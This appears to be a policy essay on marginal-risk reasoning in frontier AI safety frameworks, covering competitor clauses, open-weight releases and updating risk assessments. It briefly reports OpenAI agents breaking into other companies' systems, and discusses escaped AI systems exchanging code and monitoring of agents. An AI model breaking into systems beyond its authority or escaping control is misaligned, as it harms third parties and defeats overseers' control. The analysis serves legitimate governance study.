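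Loss of control over an AI system is another case where the risks can add up. Suppose each of several developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this way. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one does so is:

*total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of developers. Two developers make 1.99%, and ten make 9.6%. The tenth developer raises the total by about 0.91 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1 point it would have added if it had been alone. Nine careless rivals therefore give it almost no grounds for calling its own contribution small.

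The chances may not be independent, because developers use similar technology. If all ten systems shared a hidden flaw, so that either all of them failed or none did, the total would stay at 1% however many developers there were. But Williams and colleagues point out that several escaped systems might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse, which could push the total above what it would be if the chances were independent. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a developer can't assume that its contribution is close to zero.

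A developer adds less to the total risk when each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is very high. In the earlier example of three developers racing to build superintelligence, the third added only 2.88 percentage points because catastrophe was already likely without it.

OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between these kinds of risk. It covers every category the company tracks, including AI that improves itself, where the company's concerns include keeping control. The claim that a rival has already made the danger unavoidable is plausible for some kinds of misuse but needs a separate argument for accidents.

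### Anthropic's changing exception

Under Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop the catastrophe. It would consult governments first.

In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception, which had been for stopping a dangerous developer, so that it could also apply when Anthropic was merely competing with one. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. It argued that it would then add little to the risk itself. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

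The exception was in a footnote. Anthropic opened the May 2025 version by calling the policy a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Many readers understood this as a firm promise to pause if necessary.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic previously started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with less demanding commitments and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

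The company kept its existing safeguards and still promises to maintain at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. But its old policy would have required more capable models to have security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state from stealing their weights. That level of security is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and RAND had judged its highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future requirements to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

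The new policy has a procedure for decisions that rely on marginal risk. It applies when Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because its contribution is relatively low. The company must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

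If the comparison plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the board's members, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, can approve it. This requirement is a real check, but the officer also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether a rule that limits their own authority applies. The board and the trust still receive every report and can object.

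### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also made commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. The wording is from the July 2026 version.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
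| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that worries the company most. The second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make the argument about catastrophic risk. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and the July version says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

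The third promise is the most useful in the near term, because it does not depend on the whole industry. If one company develops a better filter for dangerous requests, Anthropic has to try to match it. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy this promise, since it uses competition to strengthen safeguards. It also makes judging a rival somewhat easier, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about only one measure.

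### Whether a lone pause would backfire

Anthropic justifies the new policy by arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

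The argument depends on competitors continuing at about the same speed. They probably would if the pausing company gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would be a credible sign of danger and might prompt others to act. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable would be much less likely to prompt them if the company released the model anyway.

The argument that a pause would make the world less safe also depends on the competitors being less careful. Each company can believe this about the others, but they can't all be right. If the company that takes the lead has similar safeguards, the company that pauses loses money and influence without making the world less safe. An outsider would want evidence that the competitors are less careful, and Anthropic's promised comparison with them could provide some.

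Even if competitors are worse, the benefits of staying at the frontier have to outweigh the risk the company adds by continuing. This is the hardest part to test, because nobody can measure how much a company's future safety research will reduce the chance of catastrophe. The company making the estimate also earns money if it concludes that it should continue. The board and the trust can question the estimate, but they have no better way of measuring the benefit.

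OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence against the strongest form of the argument. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

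OpenAI did this without waiting for competitors, and it has since released Astra and a successor. A company can evidently slow down for a few weeks and remain among the leaders. But the pause was short and partial, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping its own agents under control. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a company stopped for a year to prevent harm to other people.

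The episode also doesn't show a developer using a competitor clause, since OpenAI tightened its safeguards. Anthropic didn't use its clause in February 2026 either. It rewrote its policy instead, before reaching the levels that would have required much stronger safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework, and it was still working out how to codify its new training practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September. The revision may also change OpenAI's competitor clause.

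### What critics made of the new policy

Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's changes, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that the company would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and the old exception had always made the promise conditional.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a similar point about the exception in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself. Some critics understandably felt misled, since Anthropic had put the commitment in the opening lines and the exception in a footnote.

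The best defence of the change is that a company that has promised less has less reason to understate a danger. If Anthropic had kept the old promise and relied on the exception whenever meeting it became too burdensome, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

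Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. That seems right, but a company can describe a constraint honestly and still overestimate how tight it is. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for safety work and board approval for every model above a certain level of ability, and Anthropic could have promised either without falling far behind its competitors. They also argue that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to campaign harder for regulation.

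### The race to the bottom

If every developer may match the least careful one, a single company can lower the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". Unlike the gradual accumulation described earlier, it can happen at once. When one company releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, every competitor with such a clause has grounds to consider relaxing its own safeguards.

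OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival slows this process somewhat. If all developers followed that rule, none could start the decline, because each could lower its safeguards only in response to a developer with weaker ones. But a single developer without the rule could start it, and the others could then move down towards its level. They would stay there even if that developer later strengthened its safeguards, unless they chose to restore their own or another rule required it.

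Companies also have commercial reasons not to join the race. Customers and employees may prefer a company with a good safety record, and adopting safeguards early can prepare a company for future regulation. Relaxing safeguards could also increase a company's legal liability, because a company that recognised a danger and protected against it can hardly claim in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

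Courts may not accept the comparison with competitors either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have developed the cancer without that mine. If courts accepted this defence, nobody would be liable, so in some jurisdictions they hold every owner responsible. It is uncertain whether they would treat AI developers the same way.

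### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

The asbestos case raises a moral objection to competitor clauses, which is that one person's recklessness does not excuse another's. An online critic of marginal risk illustrates this with a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and has such poor security that there is a 1% chance each month of it starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless would not make its own conduct acceptable.

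The example is persuasive, but a correct estimate of marginal risk would lead to the same conclusion. If the two chances are independent, the first laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%, adding almost a full percentage point. The example is a good objection to a company treating its marginal risk as small merely because competitors are also dangerous, but not to measuring marginal risk.

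The asbestos example is a harder test because each owner's marginal contribution is zero. Anyone who still blames the owners must accept that marginal risk alone does not determine what a company may do. The same applies to a company that helps a terrorist who could have got identical help elsewhere, because the company took part in the attack even if its decision made no difference to the victims.

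One reply to the critic was that people who work on advanced AI think their work improves the chance of a good outcome, and do not usually defend it by saying that it adds little harm. The critic answered that the objection was to using marginal risk as an official standard, not to any individual's reasons. In its policy, Anthropic argues both that its added risk may be relatively low and that its presence at the frontier is beneficial, and the second claim needs its own evidence.

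The critic also argued that with only three to ten leading developers, dividing the total risk among them would not make an unacceptable risk of extinction acceptable. Another participant responded with the calculation about three racing developers, in which the last one adds much less than a third of the total risk. The critic conceded that simple division could be wrong, since several developers might each be able to cause the same catastrophe alone. But this makes the moral problem worse, because the more certain the catastrophe becomes, the less each developer appears to contribute to it.

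How hard it would be for developers to cooperate instead depends on what each wants. In what game theorists call a stag hunt, everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, so they need only reliable reassurance that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement even if the other keeps it, so the agreement needs penalties. The critic suggested that extreme risks resemble a stag hunt, because a developer who believed its project had an 80% chance of causing extinction would not want to proceed even without competitors.

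That is probably true of a developer who accepts the 80% figure. One who thinks the risk is 1% and expects enormous profits from being first may see a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help in a stag hunt, but it requires strong evidence about all of them, and Williams and colleagues find that companies lack this kind of information. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives and make monitoring easier. Monitoring would give developers the reassurance they need in a stag hunt, and the changed incentives could include the penalties needed in a prisoner's dilemma.

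## Releases that cannot be withdrawn

A developer that relaxes the safeguards on a hosted model can restore them the next day. If new evidence shows that the model helps people make weapons, the developer can filter more requests, ban accounts or shut the model down. It cannot do any of this to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes these options as "lost permanently".

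When a company fixes a flaw in a hosted model, every user gets the fix, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open-weight model works only where people choose to adopt it. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but can't undo the release.

A changing assessment therefore matters most for open weights. The developer of a hosted model can decide it is safe enough for now and reassess it next month. Before publishing weights, a developer has to judge the risk over the model's whole period of use, which may last for years. During that time, other people may give the model better tools and further training, and governments may cut the defences that made it seem safe. Because the developer can't control who modifies or uses the weights, Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted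 one.

Published weights also change every later assessment, because an open-weight model stays in the rolling baseline permanently. Grok's image editing, by contrast, left the baseline when X restricted it.

### Release now or wait six months

In a hypothetical example, a developer could publish a model's weights today. If the model is safe, people gain $10 million a month from using it. But there is a 10% chance that it has an unnoticed danger, in which case it would do $1 billion more harm than good, spread evenly over five years. Six more months of testing would reveal any danger, and the developer would then keep the weights private.

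Waiting avoids an expected $100 million of harm (10% of $1 billion). If the model is safe, waiting also loses six months of benefits, worth $60 million. That has a 90% chance, so the expected loss is $54 million. This is less than the expected harm avoided, so the developer should wait. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Situation | Harm avoided by waiting | Benefits lost by waiting | Better choice |
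|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 million | $54 million | Wait |
| The chance of danger is 5% | $50 million | $57 million | Release now |
| The benefits are $20 million a month | $100 million | $108 million | Release now |
| There is a 50% chance that someone else publishes an equivalent in six months | $50 million | $54 million | Release now |
| The model is hosted, so the developer can withdraw it after six months | $10 million | $54 million | Release now |

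In the last row, the danger and the evidence are the same as in the starting case, but the model is hosted, so it can do only six months of damage before the developer withdraws it. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value", and a developer who publishes the weights gives it up.

With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 5.7%. The better choice also depends on how good the tests are. If they would catch only half of real dangers, waiting avoids $50 million of harm instead of $100 million, and releasing now is better.

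The effect of a rival depends on when it publishes. In the table, the rival publishes at the end of the six months, after people have missed the benefits. If it instead had a 50% chance of publishing today, waiting would avoid less harm, but people would also lose fewer benefits because they could use the rival's model in the meantime. Both amounts would halve, to $50 million in avoided harm and $27 million in lost benefits, so the developer should wait after all. A developer that finds a danger can also warn the rival, which makes waiting more valuable than the table shows.

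The developer could also host the model for six months and then decide whether to publish the weights. Suppose hosting provides two-thirds of the benefits of open weights and does as much harm each month. Hosting then gains an expected $26 million, which is $36 million from the chance that the model is safe minus $10 million from the chance that it is not. Keeping the model private for those months gains nothing, and publishing at once loses an expected $46 million. Z.AI followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 in 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, though Z.AI helped to write their framework. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

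### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models shows how long an ability usually takes to become available for download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open model's score on a broad index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison for cyber abilities alone. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions are unpublished.

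| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
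| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the variation comes from how the lag is defined. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the average lag for 2026 rises from four months to six. Even that may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. The lag also grows every day until the next open release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

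Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with a lag of six or seven months, an open equivalent would arrive in October or November. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber ability that closed models made that April.

Open models can already do some of what worried researchers about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's publication list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but not yet sent them to users. The test is direct evidence about open-weight models, which tests of closed models could not provide. It makes the 2024 verdict of low marginal risk for automated attacks on software hard to defend for today's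 best open models.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model also needs to know how it compares with other open ones. Amazon published Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, released nearly four weeks earlier, scored 337. Withholding Ergo would therefore have done little to limit the general ability already available to the public, though it could still have reduced risk if Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous. Moonshot could not have justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by pointing to a better open model, because Kimi K3.1 Pro leads them all.

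### What OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two of the questions OpenAI asked before the release. The first, about absolute ability, was whether an attacker could modify the larger model until it reached the company's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

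To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the modified gpt-oss did in biology.

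| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Worse | Significantly better |
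| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and in simulated attacks on computer networks, no model succeeded without hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach the High threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small and say their results contributed to the decision to release. They gave existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI decisions because the company could do so little after release. This is reasonable when comparing gpt-oss with other open models, which nobody can withdraw either. But OpenAI's limited control after release would be a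 poor reason to count a closed model as an existing tool, since that model's developer might restrict it later.

The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same extra training. It also shows that the decision depended heavily on when it was made. SecureBio's tests do not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it finished its analysis. If OpenAI had published gpt-oss in 2024, before any of the three Chinese models existed, it would probably have been a clear advance in what open models could do in biology.

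Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could reach the High threshold through risk creep. The first question guards against this because its threshold stays the same when competitors publish new models.

### When an old release stops adding risk

Newer models have since overtaken gpt-oss. It scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026. The index does not measure biology separately, but someone looking for dangerous help would now have little reason to choose gpt-oss. If OpenAI could recall every copy, the risk would probably change little.

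The risk added by an open release can therefore rise for a while, as people find better ways to use the model, and then fall as better models replace it. Assessing the risk only on the day of release may miss the rise, while assuming that the added risk lasts forever may exaggerate the total harm. In the worked example, if a better open model made the dangerous one irrelevant after a year, the harm attributable to the release would be about $200 million instead of $1 billion, and the developer should publish now.

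Total risk may have risen even if an old model's marginal risk has fallen. The model can also remain useful to attackers if its successors need more expensive computers or if criminals have already built tools around it.

### What openness offers

People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, adapt it to their needs and keep their data private. When the model is safe, the permanence that makes a dangerous release so harmful is an advantage, because no company can change or discontinue the copies people have downloaded. A clinic that builds a service on a downloaded model, for example, can go on using it even if the developer goes out of business.

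Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose diseased cassava plants where there is no signal. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but these uses are real, and hosted services would struggle to support them. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones.

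Independent researchers benefit too, because some research on how models work requires the weights. AISI relies on open models for part of its safety research. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model by repeating the tests, including worst-case tests like OpenAI's. Usually only the developer can run such worst-case tests on a closed model.

The benefits for defenders are more disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

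Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, while most hospitals don't. Cheap models also help both attackers and defenders. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

A delayed release would still provide many of these benefits. Researchers and security companies can get early access under an agreement, as Z.AI's partners did. The farmers and the broadcaster can't rely on such agreements, but they seldom need a model that is among the world's best at hacking. The case for immediate open release is therefore strongest for models well behind the frontier, which are also the least likely to add risk.

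### Monitoring instead of restricting

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared three approaches to open weights: restricting them, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring, without restrictions on the systems then available. It found too little evidence to show that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

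The advice to monitor was sensible for the models of 2024, when the chance of serious danger seemed low. But monitoring can't undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, so it helps only if the government learns enough from one release to act before the next.

The monitoring now exists, at least in part. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, British and American government testers examined the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of the most recent leading models. The result was reassuring, but the testers probably could not have delayed the release if they had found something alarming, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and they had only 11 days.

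The government has been less consistent about what to do with such evidence. In early August 2026, the White House showed companies a voluntary plan for testing advanced models before release. The plan would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that the government might review open models later if their abilities jumped.

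About a week later, the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models after all (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*). By the end of the month it was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite opposition from Nvidia and other technology companies (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The testing plan was still unpublished that month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

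The original exemption had some logic. If open models trail closed ones by several months, the government will usually have tested a closed model of similar ability already. But that test doesn't cover what people can do after removing the safeguards. A plan that tests only closed models also concentrates on those a company could still withdraw after release, whereas a bad result could keep open weights out of circulation only before release.

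### Testing again

Tse and colleagues, whose framework appeared in November 2026, advise developers to repeat the affected safety tests, rather than rely on old results, after any material change to a model's training data, later stages of training, architecture, tool use, ability to act as an agent, or method of release. Moving from a hosted service to open weights changes the method of release, so it requires new tests even if the model is identical.

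These triggers mostly concern changes that the developer makes and knows about. They don't clearly cover cases where a stranger attaches an old model to better software or a government closes a fact-checking programme. The framework partly makes up for this by advising developers to review periodically whether growing abilities have changed the appropriate release threshold. It also suggests looking for indirect signs of misuse, such as abuse of similar hosted models and modified copies on public download sites.

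Under the framework, how much danger a society can tolerate also depends on its defences at the time of release. This is hard to apply to open weights, which reach every country at once. A model might be acceptable only where DNA suppliers check their orders and companies install patches quickly. A developer that publishes worldwide would have to consider the countries with the weakest defences, and how those defences might change while people still use the model.

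If new tests show that a published model is too dangerous, then under the framework, responsibility moves from the developer to everyone else. Download sites can remove copies, DNA suppliers can tighten their checks, and software companies can fix the flaws the model is good at finding. These measures take time, so a warning is much more useful if it comes early.

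## When and how to revise an assessment

Early warning is possible only if someone notices that an assessment no longer fits the facts. This is hard when the assessment gives only a verdict, such as "low marginal risk". Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 verdict on software flaws was easy to check two years later because they had stated their assumptions about defenders' access to the best tools.

### What to write down

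*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI. The participants wanted assessors to track the assumptions behind each number in an estimate, the evidence for those assumptions, and how confident the assessor is. When new information arrives, whoever maintains the estimate can then look up which numbers it affects.

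A marginal risk assessment needs at least the entries below. In this invented example, an assessor concludes on 1 March that a hosted model adds little to criminals' ability to break into companies through recently patched flaws.

| Entry | What the assessor assumed | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tools | The March version, with a code editor and $100 of computing per attempt | Someone writes far more exploits with better tools or a larger budget |
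| Baseline | The best open-weight model on 1 March | A better open-weight model comes out |
| Attackers | Small groups with no exploit specialist | Investigators find many more groups trying, or more skilled ones |
| Safeguards | Filters stop 90% of harmful requests | A method of getting past the filters spreads online |
| Societal defences | Most companies install patches within a week | A survey finds that most now take a month |

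Assessors should choose the observations in the last column before they see any new evidence, because an awkward result is easy to explain away afterwards. They should also note whether each observation would raise or lower the estimate. For example, a better open-weight model would lower it.

OpenAI has adopted part of this practice. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Outsiders can help watch for those conditions only if OpenAI discloses them.

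Assumptions can also fail together. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, so an assessor who was wrong about the first should recheck the second. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, too many to study closely. The assessor can narrow the work by changing one assumption at a time, seeing how much the conclusion changes, and monitoring less closely the assumptions that barely affect it.

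### Where new evidence comes from

New capability tests are usually the fastest source of evidence, since a developer can run many of them in days. They show what a model can do under controlled conditions, but a real attacker faces defenders who react. OpenAI's framework treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because people may later get more out of the model with better tools or prompts.

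Usage logs record what people ask a hosted model to do. The developer can see whether harmful requests are becoming more common and which ones get past the filters. But the logs don't show what users do with the answers, and they don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Changes in the logs can also be ambiguous. If the number of blocked requests doubles, there may be twice as many attackers, or the filter may have improved.

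Threat intelligence, or what investigators learn about particular hostile groups, can fill some of these gaps. It can show that a group has bought new tools or changed its targets before anyone reports an attack. However, investigators know most about the groups they already follow, and they find less when governments and platforms cut their funding, as happened when the United States cut funding for work on foreign propaganda.

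Incident reports are the only one of these sources that directly records harm, but they come after the harm has happened. Jackson and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Developers may publicise their successes and leave out failures. Reports of an attack may omit which tools the attackers used, and the standard databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely. The detail most often missing is what AI contributed, which a marginal risk assessor needs to know.

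Different groups hold these sources. Developers have the logs, governments have much of the intelligence, and companies know how quickly they install patches. Some workshop participants wanted an independent body to collect reports, like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. Participants also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a danger before a fix exists. Both ideas seem sensible, though a shared database would help with marginal risk only if contributors reported whether the attackers had used a model, and which one.

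### By the calendar or by events

Workshop participants did not reach a consensus on how often to update an estimate, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. An assessor who relies only on a schedule may update too little during rapid change and do unnecessary work at other times. According to Jackson and colleagues, plausible triggers for an update include a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption.

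An assessment can go out of date within months. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A yearly review completed that August would have been badly out of date by November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity.

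Anthropic's first policy called for comprehensive tests every three months, which the company found led its teams to favour frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval, calling for tests after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources and methods behind a model.

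Reviews triggered by events can miss gradual changes. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month. At that rate, an assessor who checks prices monthly and reopens the assessment only if they have halved since the previous check will never reopen it, although prices will fall by 92% over the year. If the assessor instead compares each price with the one in the last full assessment, the trigger will go off in the fourth month. Slow losses of moderators or fact-checkers can be missed in the same way. Assessors therefore need some scheduled reviews, and they should measure change from the last full assessment.

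Anthropic now uses both methods. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It publishes a separate analysis earlier if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

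In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous one. For certain models that it began using internally between reports, it must say whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. Reviewing past decisions is valuable because a company that doesn't may never find out how often its judgements were wrong.

Still, both triggers for an early analysis depend on a model that is more capable or more dangerous than earlier ones, and marginal risk can change while the model stays the same. If a new trial showed that an old model helped novices far more than anyone had thought, or if a government closed an agency that the assessment relied on, the policy would not require anything until the next report, which could be almost six months away. Anthropic might well act sooner.

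Events can also force a company to revise the rules it uses to assess models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 because most of it dated from 2023 and the company's models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

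### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require the largest developers to keep their assessments current. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details for Europe. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the underlying law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

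A company that signs the code's safety chapter must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It also runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when more people get access to the model. It must review its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate.

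The code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving "similar models", even if another company made them. The Hugging Face incident could have obliged OpenAI's competitors to review their frameworks if it gave them reason to think the risks from their own models were unacceptable. Other examples are a material change in a model's abilities and a safeguard becoming less effective. The examples don't include weaker societal defences, but a company could hardly ignore them if they materially changed the risk.

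The rules for individual models have a gap. OpenAI says in its framework that it applies them by updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

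The first of these exceptions suits an assessment of what a model can do, but it is a poor fit for marginal risk, which can rise because attackers have found new tools or defenders have lost staff. The general duty to update would still apply in those cases, but only if somebody at the company had noticed the change, whereas a scheduled review is meant to catch changes that nobody has noticed.

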